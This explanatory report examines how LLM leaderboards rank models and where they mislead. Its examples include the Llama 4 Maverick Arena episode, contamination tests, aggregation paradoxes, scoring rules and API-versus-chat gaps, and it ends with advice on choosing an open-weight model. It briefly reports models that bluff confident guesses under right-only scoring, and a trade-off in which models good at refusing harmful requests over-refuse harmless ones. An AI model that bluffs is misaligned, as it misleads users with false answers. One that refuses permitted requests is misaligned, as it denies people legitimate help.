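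Open-weight models can also lose rank when their rivals don't tune for the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. About 88% of open-weight models had become inactive, compared with 80% of closed ones. An inactive model keeps its old votes while visitors' questions change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. But the difference between 88% and 80% is small, and the simulation doesn't show how far any real model has moved.

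### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of tuning for the Arena involves Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025. Meta's announcement, which Willison reproduces, gave an Arena rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but the weights Meta made available for download were from a different version.

Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which the model's replies were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled the model experimental. But readers were not told that the result did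 not apply to the freely available model.

Arena added the downloadable version of Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Someone who chose Maverick for its second place would have downloaded a model ranked thirty places lower. The Decoder adds that the differences in score between models were often marginal, so the loss of quality is smaller than a fall of thirty places suggests.

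Arena's correction for style lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth, still far above the released model. Either the correction removes too little of the effect of style, or the two versions differed in other ways that voters noticed.

The released models had mixed results on other tests. Maverick scored 49 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek V3. On Fiction.live's test of long stories, which requires keeping track of changes over time and of what each character knows, Maverick did no better than the older Llama 3.3 70B. It scored 28.1% on stories of 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A high Arena rank poorly predicted performance on this kind of reasoning, though Meta blamed some of the early results on faulty set-ups at the companies hosting the model.

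The answer format also affected scores. Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers worded as "The best answer is A". Accepting them raised the smaller Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 on the index, but Maverick only from 49 to 50. A developer that knew the expected wording could have gained the same 7 points for Scout by fine-tuning it to use that wording, without improving its reasoning.

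None of this shows that Meta trained Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied it, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes a later interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account fits selection and tuning better than contamination.

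### A test made from new research papers

Researchers can look for contamination by writing new questions and seeing which models do worse on them. Liang and colleagues built ArxivRoll, which makes such questions automatically from recent research papers in eight fields. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with the right sentences, or choose the passage that comes next. They plan to create a new test every six months, use it once and then publish it.

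The new tests ranked models fairly similarly to the Arena. Spearman's ρ was 0.76 for ordering sentences, 0.73 for choosing the next passage and 0.61 for filling gaps. Kendall's τ was 0.60, 0.55 and 0.55, so the two rankings agreed on roughly 80% of pairs. The study's models ranged in strength from GPT-J-6B, released in 2021, to Claude 4 Sonnet. If the comparison with the Arena covered a similar range, much of the agreement comes from pairs of models with very different abilities, which are easy to rank.

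To measure overestimation, Liang and colleagues compare a model's accuracy on a public test, P, with its accuracy on a new test in the same field, F:

2 × (P − F) / (P + F)

They average this over the fields and add a similar term for tests without a counterpart. The totals for 14 models ranged from 0.48 to 1.41, with the highest in the Qwen and Phi families. Liang and colleagues treat a high total as a sign of contamination or of training too narrowly for public benchmarks.

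Such a total is hard to interpret, because a new test may be harder. A model with 70% on a public test and 25% on a new one would score 0.95 by the formula, whether or not it had seen any of the questions before. Only differences between models could reveal uneven inflation, and some of those differences have another explanation. Liang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens, too few for a model that reasons at length before answering. Phi-4-reasoning got between 1% and 3% of the ordering questions right, although random guessing among four options would average 25%. Qwen3-14B scored about 5%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 29%. The models with very low scores probably failed to answer in the required form, which would make them look overestimated even if their training data were clean.

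Liang and colleagues also calculated the measure from ranks instead of accuracies. Across the 14 models, the two versions correlate weakly, at about 0.23. A model whose score fell sharply on the new test therefore did not necessarily change much in rank, though 14 models are too few to be sure.

### Public and hidden rounds in an agent competition

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison. It studied a competition in which teams wrote programs that guide a language model through industrial maintenance tasks. In the planning track, teams improved how the program plans a task, and in the execution track, how it carries out a fixed plan. The organisers scored each program on 11 public scenarios, then in a final round on 11 hidden ones involving unfamiliar kinds of equipment.

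| Track | Teams | Spearman's ρ, public and hidden | 95% interval | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 0.69 | 0.36 to 0.87 | −11.3 points |
| Execution | 13 | −0.13 | −0.64 to 0.45 | −1.4 points |

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that leaderboards should rank systems by how well their results carry over to new conditions. The interval for execution comes from their paper. They give only the upper end of the interval for planning, about 0.85, so the table uses Fisher's interval for planning.

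The interval for the execution result runs from a strong negative correlation to a moderate positive one, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* calls the result only suggestive. Each scenario was worth 9 percentage points, and the 13 teams had only five different public scores. The public leader fell from 73% to 45%, completing five scenarios instead of eight. With so few scenarios, small chance differences can change much of the ranking.

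Selection could also explain part of the fall in the planning track. The organisers took each team's best public submission into the hidden round, so some teams advanced with a lucky score, as a developer might on the Arena. The hidden scenarios may also have been harder. Either could have happened even if no team had trained on the public scenarios.

These correlations are little help in choosing a language model, because every team built its program around the same open-weight model, Llama 3 70B. But they suggest that a short public test is a weak basis for predicting results on new tasks, even when the model stays the same.

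### Do open-weight models fall further than closed ones?

Some people suspect that open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, do well on public benchmarks and much worse on new questions. There is little good evidence for or against this. A fair test would give both open-weight and closed models a set of public questions and an equally difficult set of withheld ones, then compare how much each group's scores drop on the withheld set.

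The ArxivRoll data allow a partial check on two Chinese models. Averaged over the eight fields, DeepSeek V3 put 45% of the passages in the right order and Kimi K2 put 42%. The eight closed models ranged from 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude 4 Sonnet at 43% and GPT-4o at 41%. Each average has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so most of the differences could be noise.

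The two Chinese models did not collapse on this test, but their accuracy on new questions doesn't show how far they fell from their public scores, and ordering sentences is a narrow skill. The test's label, 2024b, suggests that the papers date from late 2024. The training data for models trained in 2025 may therefore include the papers, though not the questions. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026.

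Withheld tests are also harder to keep secret from the developers of closed models, because the questions normally have to go to their servers. Sometimes the developer has a closer connection to the test. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and that OpenAI and Epoch AI kept the funding secret until the release of OpenAI's o3 model. According to the paper, they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it kept the agreement, though this is not evidence that it broke it.

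If a future study finds that open-weight models fall further than closed ones, it will need to rule out causes other than contamination and tuning for the leaderboard. The open-weight models may be smaller than closed models with the same public scores, and so know less about unfamiliar topics. A hosting company may also have set them up badly, as Meta said happened with Llama 4.

### Why developers keep tuning

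Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, used game theory to ask whether developers competing on a leaderboard would ever stop tuning for it. In their model, each developer chooses how much effort e to spend on benchmark-specific training, and gets

reward for the model's rank − cost of e

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two developers compete, with first place worth 10 and second place worth 4. If neither tunes for the leaderboard, the weaker model ranks second, but its developer can take first place with tuning effort worth 2, gaining 6 before subtracting that effort. The stronger model's developer then tunes a little and retakes the lead. The weaker model's developer stops tuning because it no longer helps, and the stronger model's developer stops because it no longer needs to tune. Both are back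 where they started, so no pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues prove two results about this game. If an equilibrium exists, nobody tunes and the models rank by their underlying quality. It exists only if, for every pair of neighbours in the ranking, overtaking costs at least as much as the better place is worth:

c(e_r) ≥ R_(r−1) − R_r

Here e_r is the effort the model in place r needs to pass the one above it, c is the cost of that effort, and R_r is the reward for place r.

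The abstract of *Leaderboard Incentives* states that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but the theorem says so only if overtaking pays for at least one pair. This is plausible when models are nearly level and first place brings a lot of attention, but Chen and colleagues did not measure what a better rank is worth to developers. The theorem also covers only definite choices of effort, and leaves open whether a stable outcome exists in which developers choose at random. It rests on several further assumptions:

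- One number captures each model's quality on the benchmark. The developers know these numbers, but the leaderboard does not.
- Rewards depend only on rank. All developers face the same costs, and each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before.
- With equal tuning, the better model scores higher. Tuning brings smaller and smaller gains, and the extra effort a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.
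- Scores contain no noise, and ties do not favour the weaker model.

The proposed remedy is to fine-tune every model equally before the test, the procedure that Zhang and colleagues used to make benchmark rankings agree. Because tuning has diminishing returns, a developer's extra effort then raises its model's score less. With enough equal tuning, overtaking a rival is no longer worth the effort, so in the only equilibrium no developer tunes further and models rank in order of quality.

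Chen and colleagues checked their assumptions on five open-weight Qwen2.5 models, using Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without equal tuning, 18 extra training steps changed the order of two models. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, changing the order would take at least 384,668 more. That figure is extrapolated from curves fitted to only 3,000 steps, so its exact size is unreliable, but equal tuning clearly made the order harder to change.

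The example is also an easy case, because its five models range widely in size, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Rivals at the top of a leaderboard are much closer in quality, so the same amount of equal tuning would deter them less. Noisy scores would weaken the deterrent further, because a developer could gain a place by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out noisy scores and uncertainty about competitors.

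An appendix to *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English models, makes a different assumption about rewards and reaches a different result. It treats contamination as a game in which a developer gains in proportion to how far its contamination exceeds the average of the others. Contamination also has drawbacks, including a penalty if someone detects it. Depending on these drawbacks, the game settles either with no contamination or with every developer contaminating to the same degree. In the second case, developers accept the drawbacks without gaining any advantage over one another. Scores are inflated, but if contamination helps all the models equally, the ranking is the same as if no one had contaminated.

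## What goes wrong when one leaderboard is taken as a measure of general ability?

Even if nobody has gamed a leaderboard, the model in first place may not be the most able one in general. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The leaderboard's tests fairly represent the tasks that matter.
2. Other reasonable ways of combining the scores would put the same model first.
3. A higher score on a test reflects more ability, and not a habit of guessing or practice with the answer format.
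4. Models keep roughly the same order in real use as in the test.

### Which tasks count?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected performance over every task it might face:

generality = average of f(t), for tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of meeting each task. A leaderboard uses a fixed set of tasks, so its average matches the average over Q only if that set resembles a sample from Q. Dhar and colleagues imagine an engineer who builds a robot for handball and badminton that excels at both but fails at polo.

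It is hard to decide what Q should be. A hospital and a games studio give a model very different work, so the best model for one could be a poor choice for the other. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but this leaves open whose tasks it should represent. Unless one model is better at nearly everything, no single ranking of general ability is correct.

An average also doesn't show where a model fails. Two models can have the same mean even if one fails only on easy tasks and the other only on the hardest. Dhar and colleagues propose measuring how closely a model's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty, and count tighter clustering as more general. But under their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 counts as more general than one that solves everything up to difficulty 10, because its successes are less spread out. The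 measure might therefore be useful alongside an average but can't replace it.

### Do the tests measure what their names say?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 open-weight and closed models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that were too easy or too sensitive to formatting, then compared how the models ranked on the rest. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, rankings on two reasoning tests should agree more closely than rankings on a reasoning test and a knowledge test, but often they did not. Only summarisation was clearly distinct from the other capabilities in the study.

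This partly supports the use of a single capability ranking, since the choice of capability tests seems to matter less than one would expect from their labels. But the open-weight models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and almost any test would separate the smallest from the largest. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of a general factor before comparing the labels.

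By contrast, rankings on safety tests, which covered bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, often had correlations near zero or negative, even between tests with the same label. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, which check whether a model turns down harmless requests, so averaging the two scores would hide this trade-off.

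Some tests seem to measure something other than what they are named for. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might answer John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

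Benchmark developers could catch such problems by checking construct validity before publishing, but many don't. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) audited 445 benchmarks published at leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. They searched 46,114 articles for keywords, used a language model to narrow the results to 522, and had 29 experts make the final selection and review it.

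| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares itself with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is generous because it includes articles that only argue that their design is realistic. But a benchmark can be valid even if its developers never showed that it was. The audit also counts every benchmark once, while leaderboards draw on a few famous ones, so these percentages may not describe the tests behind any particular ranking. When two experts reviewed the same article, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

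The 16.0% figure is the most relevant to rankings because, without an estimate of uncertainty, a reader cannot tell whether a one-point lead is a real difference or luck.

Bean and colleagues also give an example of how a good test can represent an ability badly. The AIME mathematics contest bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high AIME score therefore doesn't show that a model can solve the same problems with large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

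### The averaging rule

Suppose a leaderboard has one test with two answer options per question and another with ten. Random guessing would score about 50% on the first and 10% on the second.

| Model | Two-option test | Ten-option test | Raw average | Average after rescaling for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 50 | 65 | 52.2 |
| Y | 74 | 58 | 66 | 50.7 |

Y has the higher raw average, but rescaling each score so that guessing earns 0, as Hugging Face did, puts X ahead. X's rescaled scores are 60 and 44.4, which average 52.2, while Y's are 48 and 53.3, which average 50.7.

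The order changes because rescaling also changes how much each test counts. On the two-option test, 50 points separate guessing from full marks, so each raw point becomes 2 rescaled points. On the ten-option test the gap is 90 points, so each raw point becomes 1.11. X's 6-point lead on the two-option test therefore grows to 12 points, while Y's 8-point lead on the ten-option test grows to 8.9.

Another rule could divide each lead by the standard deviation of all models' scores on that test, so that the test with the widest spread doesn't dominate. If the standard deviations were 12 and 6, X's lead would be worth 0.5 and Y's 1.33, and Y would be first again. Counting the tests each model wins gives a tie. All these rules are defensible, so it is reasonable to conclude that X and Y are about level overall and good at different things, which a leaderboard doesn't show when it ranks one above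 the other.

### Tests as voters

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) also treats a leaderboard as an election, with the tests as voters. Some leaderboards average each model's scores, while others use only the order of the models on each test and rank them by win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against other models.

Win rates avoid the problem of different scales but create another. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models are ranked on nine tests, and then a fourth model, D, is added.

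| Number of tests | Order of the three models | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7. After D joins, B has 19 wins, A has 16, D has 10 and C has 9. (The paper prints 17 for A, but this doesn't affect the order.) B now leads, although the order of A, B and C on each test is unchanged. B gained more than A because it beats D on all nine tests, while A beats D on only six.

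One could instead compare the models in pairs, ranking the one that wins on more tests higher. But A beats B on six of the nine tests, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so whichever model is ranked first, another beats it on a majority of the tests.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. Applied to leaderboards with at least three models, the theorem says that no rule for combining rankings can do all of the following:

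- produce a consistent ranking whatever orders the tests give
- put one model above another whenever every test does
- avoid simply copying one test
- decide between two models only from how the tests order those two

Ranking by win rate fails the last condition, as the example shows.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to leaderboards that average scores, and adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. These leaderboards are instead sensitive to how much weight each test gets. Zhang and Hardt studied this with the top 100 models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They simulated replacing part of each test's answer key with random answers. This shrinks the differences between models on that test but should preserve their order, much like giving the test less weight. They then searched for the combination of changes that altered the overall ranking most.

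When they allowed about 99% of a test's answers to be randomised, 54% of pairs of models swapped places in the worst case they found. Few people would call randomising that many answers a trivial change, since it practically removes the test. When they kept at least half of the answers on every test, 13% of pairs swapped, and one model still moved by 45% of the length of the ranking. Weights chosen in good faith would probably disrupt the ranking less than weights found by searching for the worst case, but the result is still a good reason not to read much into a model's exact place among the top 100.

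The problem gets worse when a leaderboard combines accuracy with speed or cost. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examined open-weight and closed models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, treating each measure as a voter. In formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. Each model beat one of the others on two of the three measures, forming a cycle. The study found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

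They also ranked 15 models on world history by their average rank for accuracy, time and length. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

The choice of measures exaggerates the difficulty somewhat. In the formal logic example, average answer lengths were between 1 and 2 bytes, so a difference of less than one character counted as much as a 16-point difference in accuracy. Someone who cares only about accuracy can ignore both results.

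Gordienko and colleagues argue that a sound combined ranking is often possible. One sufficient condition is that the models can be put in a single order where, on every measure, results get steadily worse on either side of a single best model. Comparing models by majority then produces no cycles. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried (41%).

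### Credit for guessing

Most benchmarks, including those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, give credit only for right answers. If a model's best guess on a one-point question has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* surveys ten popular benchmarks and finds only one exception, WildBench, where a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than a reply with invented details.

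Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with four options each. The first answers 60 questions correctly and leaves the other 40 blank. The second answers 55 correctly and picks an option at random for the other 45, which on average adds 11.25 right answers and 33.75 wrong ones.

| Scoring rule | Cautious model | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| One point per right answer | 60 | 66.25 |
| The same, rescaled for chance | 46.7 | 55 |
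| Minus 1 point per wrong answer | 60 | 32.5 |
| Minus 3 points per wrong answer | 60 | −35 |

Under the usual scoring rule, a model that guesses when it can't work out the answer can rank above a model that can work out more answers but leaves the other questions blank. Rescaling scores for chance doesn't fix this, because it also deducts points from the second model for guesses it never made.

The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a probability p of being right, an answer is then worth

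p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 3 points for t = 0.75. (The paper gives the second as 2, but its own formula yields 3.) A bluffer that understood the instruction would stop guessing, so its scores would not stay as low as in the table.

It is unclear how far guessing distorts real rankings. The rule favours no model if they all guess when unsure, or if they cannot decline to answer, as on BBH. The distortion is greatest when developers have trained only some models to admit doubt, and the paper doesn't measure how often that happens. Artificial Analysis has partly adopted the idea, but avoiding made-up answers in AA-Omniscience counts for only 5% of its Intelligence Index.

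### Answer format

Models can also gain points from the layout of a question. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, showed this with 1,000 meaningless questions. Each consisted of random words and four random answers, one of them arbitrarily marked correct, so a model with no other clues would score about 25%. But the prompt also contained five worked examples, in which the correct answer was always in the same position as in the test question. Some of the 13 open-weight models tested, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, used this pattern and scored above 95%.

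The researchers then replaced the letters A to D with dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, which a small program matched to the nearest option. Median scores on the nonsense questions fell by 12.5 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model. The examples in an ordinary benchmark are arranged less helpfully, so models can gain less from this trick on a real leaderboard.

Agreement between real benchmarks is more relevant to rankings, and the new format mostly left it unchanged. However, GPQA, a test of expert science questions, agreed more closely with two easier tests, ARC and CommonsenseQA. INCLUDE, which has questions in Spanish, French, Italian and German, agreed less closely with the English tests. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the shared letter format had made ability in English look more like ability in other languages than it is. That is plausible, but with only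 13 models, these shifts could easily be due to chance.

Desai and colleagues found that, among their tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all others, the label no longer helped. The effects of format and subject are hard to separate, because refusal tests tend to use a language model as judge while reasoning tests tend to have an answer key. Still, anyone comparing a leaderboard with a specialised test should check whether the two are scored in the same way.

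### Testing conditions

Leaderboards usually test closed models through a programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts to a model directly. Most people instead use a chat website or app, where the company may add hidden instructions and other processing. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts through both routes to seven closed systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. They ran nine benchmarks five times each between March and May 2026, with personalisation and web search switched off where possible.

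All seven systems scored lower in the chat product, by 3.4 percentage points on average. A uniform drop would leave the ranking alone, but this one was uneven. Across the nine benchmarks, the average Spearman's ρ between the two rankings was only 0.52, and some pairs from the same company swapped places:

| Benchmark | System | Score through the API | Score in the chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
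| BBQ | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| BBQ | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Winogrande | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| Winogrande | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

Range restriction explains much of the low average. On MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, ρ was 0.11. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, ρ was 0.96. Only large differences carried over to the chat products, which is a problem for leaderboards because small differences usually decide the top places.

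Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat results through the API. Adding the publicly known parts of the companies' hidden instructions reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These averages ignore the direction of each difference, which is why they exceed 3.4.) Changing how randomly the models chose their words had no significant effect. The researchers could not confirm that the chat product and the API used the same version of each model, so different versions may account for part of the gap, but the gap affects people who use the chat product whatever its cause.

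The study included no open-weight models, but people who use these through a hosting company can run into a similar problem. In August 2025, Willison reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that Artificial Analysis had tested one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, at several hosts. Scores on the AIME contest varied widely, even though each was an average of 32 runs. According to Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Amazon's service was 6.3 percentage points behind the leading host on GPQA Diamond, and a different host came first on each of three benchmarks. Durner adds that higher accuracies have since appeared, so some of the differences were probably early faults.

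Such faults can affect leaderboards too. Epoch AI considers bugs and instability at hosting companies the biggest source of errors in its field, particularly for new models. A new open-weight model may therefore get a poor first score because of its host, just when most people are looking at it.

### What mistakes cost buyers, developers and regulators

A buyer who relies on one leaderboard can end up with the wrong model, as happened to anyone who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick because of its Arena rank. People who used gpt-oss-120b through a host whose service was slow to mature got less accurate answers than they would have expected from its published scores. Neither case has a known financial cost, and companies have little reason to publicise bad purchases, so it is hard to say how much such mistakes usually cost.

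Developers use published scores to judge whether their own work is an improvement. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the difference to test settings. A rival whose model scored 60% would have looked 5 points behind by Anthropic's figure but 5 points ahead by Epoch's, and might have abandoned a good training method or kept a bad one. Developers also shape their models to suit the scoring rule. If *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is right, one harm of rewarding guesses is that users get confident false answers.

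Regulators have also begun to rely on benchmarks. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, benchmarks can help decide whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra legal duties. A misleading score could spare a risky model those duties or impose them on a harmless one. Safety scores are a greater worry, because a capability ranking is a poor guide to them. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases. An official who took it as evidence of fairness might be relying mainly on a measure of reasoning. This finding documents a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that the gap has caused harm.

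### The case for a single number

Looking up a model's rank is free, whereas Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 chips, which are among the more expensive AI processors, to run their models on all 56 benchmarks. A leaderboard also lets people compare hundreds of models, when few buyers could test even ten themselves.

A leaderboard score is often a roughly accurate measure of general ability. One broad factor accounts for most of the variation across capability tests, and in Zhu's study the average of eleven benchmarks predicted results on a twelfth well. Developers also usually report scores honestly. When Epoch AI compared their GPQA results with its own measurements for leading models from 2023 to 2025, most matched closely, and the 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusual.

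A forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, explains why a flawed measure can still put models in roughly the right order. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, even if the test is mediocre. The inference goes from the score to whatever the test measures, and from there to the ability one cares about, and it works as long as both correlations are positive.

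How well a leaderboard score measures an ability depends on how strong the two correlations are. If the first is 0.9 and the second 0.8, and nothing else connects the score with the ability, the correlation between score and ability is their product, 0.72. With roughly normal scores, ranking models by score would then put about 76% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The share would be lower among models of similar strength.

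The size of a lead is much harder to interpret than its direction. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. The gap between two Arena ratings translates exactly into the odds of winning a vote, but a model that wins 99.9% of comparisons on coding tasks isn't a thousand times better at coding. On Epoch AI's index, the distance between two models depends on the S-shaped curve Epoch chose to fit. According to the essay, other curves can fit the scores just as well, and would change some of the distances but leave the broad picture much the same. A buyer can therefore use an index to guess which of two models is better, but not to decide whether the better one is worth twice the price.

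## How should one choose an open-weight model for a specialised reasoning task?

A leaderboard is good enough for drawing up a shortlist, but the final choice needs a test made from the task itself. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Decide how the model will run: on what hardware, with what prompt and output limit, and with or without fine-tuning.
2. Use a leaderboard to discard models that are clearly weaker than others that fit the hardware.
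3. Keep several of the rest, even if they are some places apart.
4. Give all of them the same fresh questions from the task, under the conditions chosen in step 1.
5. Compare them question by question. If two are too close to separate, take the cheaper or faster one.

### The shortlist

How far down the leaderboard to look depends on how well it predicts the task. Suppose scores on both are roughly normal with a correlation of r, and one model leads another by g standard deviations on the leaderboard. The probability that the leader is also better at the task is

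Φ(rg / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Lead on the leaderboard | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 56% | 64% | 77% |
| 1 standard deviation | 62% | 76% | 93% |
| 2 standard deviations | 73% | 92% | over 99% |

The Arena had a correlation of 0.70 with performance on the detective cases. On a task like that, a model two standard deviations behind the leader on the leaderboard has only an 8% chance of outperforming it, so one can drop that model. A model half a standard deviation behind has a 36% chance, and if there are several such models, at least one of them is quite likely to beat the leader. For moral dilemmas, where the correlation may be 0.4 or lower, a leaderboard can rule out only very weak models. Most published correlations come from 10 to 30 models, so it is safer to assume a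 low value and keep an extra candidate or two.

A shortlist of models from different families is more useful than one with several versions of the same base model, which tend to share its weaknesses. It also helps to check that the leaderboard ranking is for the version people can download, because Llama 4 Maverick's second place on the Arena was for a different version.

### The test

A model may have been trained on public benchmark questions, so the test needs new ones, with each type of question roughly as common as it is in real use. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) built tests of 1,000 questions in four ways, including choosing questions at random and matching the mix of subjects on Chatbot Arena, and repeated this 100 times. Changing the mix alone could reverse the order of two models and change which model a buyer would select, even when the overall ranking stayed broadly the same.

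The conditions of use include the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A temperature of zero makes scores steadier, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against testing at zero unless the model will also be used at zero. Zero can also change the average score. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right ranges evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the questions. At its normal temperature it averages 2/3. At zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets every question right where its chance was above 1/2, and its score rises to 3/4.

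### How many questions?

If two models answer separate sets of n questions, the 95% margin on the difference between their accuracies is

1.96 × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n)

where p_A and p_B are the two accuracies. At 70% accuracy and 200 questions, this is 1.96 × √(0.42/200), or 9.0 points.

Giving both models the same questions shrinks the margin at no extra cost. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the difference. What matters is q, the share of questions that only one of them gets right:

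1.96 × √((q − D²)/n)

Here D is the difference in accuracy, and D² is usually small enough to ignore. If q is 20%, 200 questions give a margin of 6.2 points. For example, if only A is right on 26 questions and only B on 14, A leads by 6 points, which could still be luck.

| Questions | Margin, separate questions | Margin, same questions | Real difference the paired test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
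| 200 | 9.0 points | 6.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 500 | 5.7 points | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.0 points | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |

A q of 20% is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores on a question is usually close to p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 70% accuracy.

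The last column is larger than the margin because a test detects a real difference equal to its margin only about half the time. To detect a difference of δ 80% of the time, Miller's formula for planning a test requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q/δ²

questions, or about 1,740 for a difference of 3 points. Miller's own example needs only 969, mainly because it assumes no randomness in the models' answers. (It also uses a variance of 1/9 where its assumptions imply 1/12, which would reduce the answer to 727.)

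Someone choosing a model may not need this much certainty. With 200 questions, a model that is really 3 points better still scores higher about 83% of the time, and picking the worse one loses only 3 points of accuracy. Comparing more candidates makes a lucky lead more likely, though. Five candidates form ten pairs, and the Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for this, widens the margin on 200 questions from about 6 points to 9. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed a public leaderboard with a correction for multiple comparisons and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

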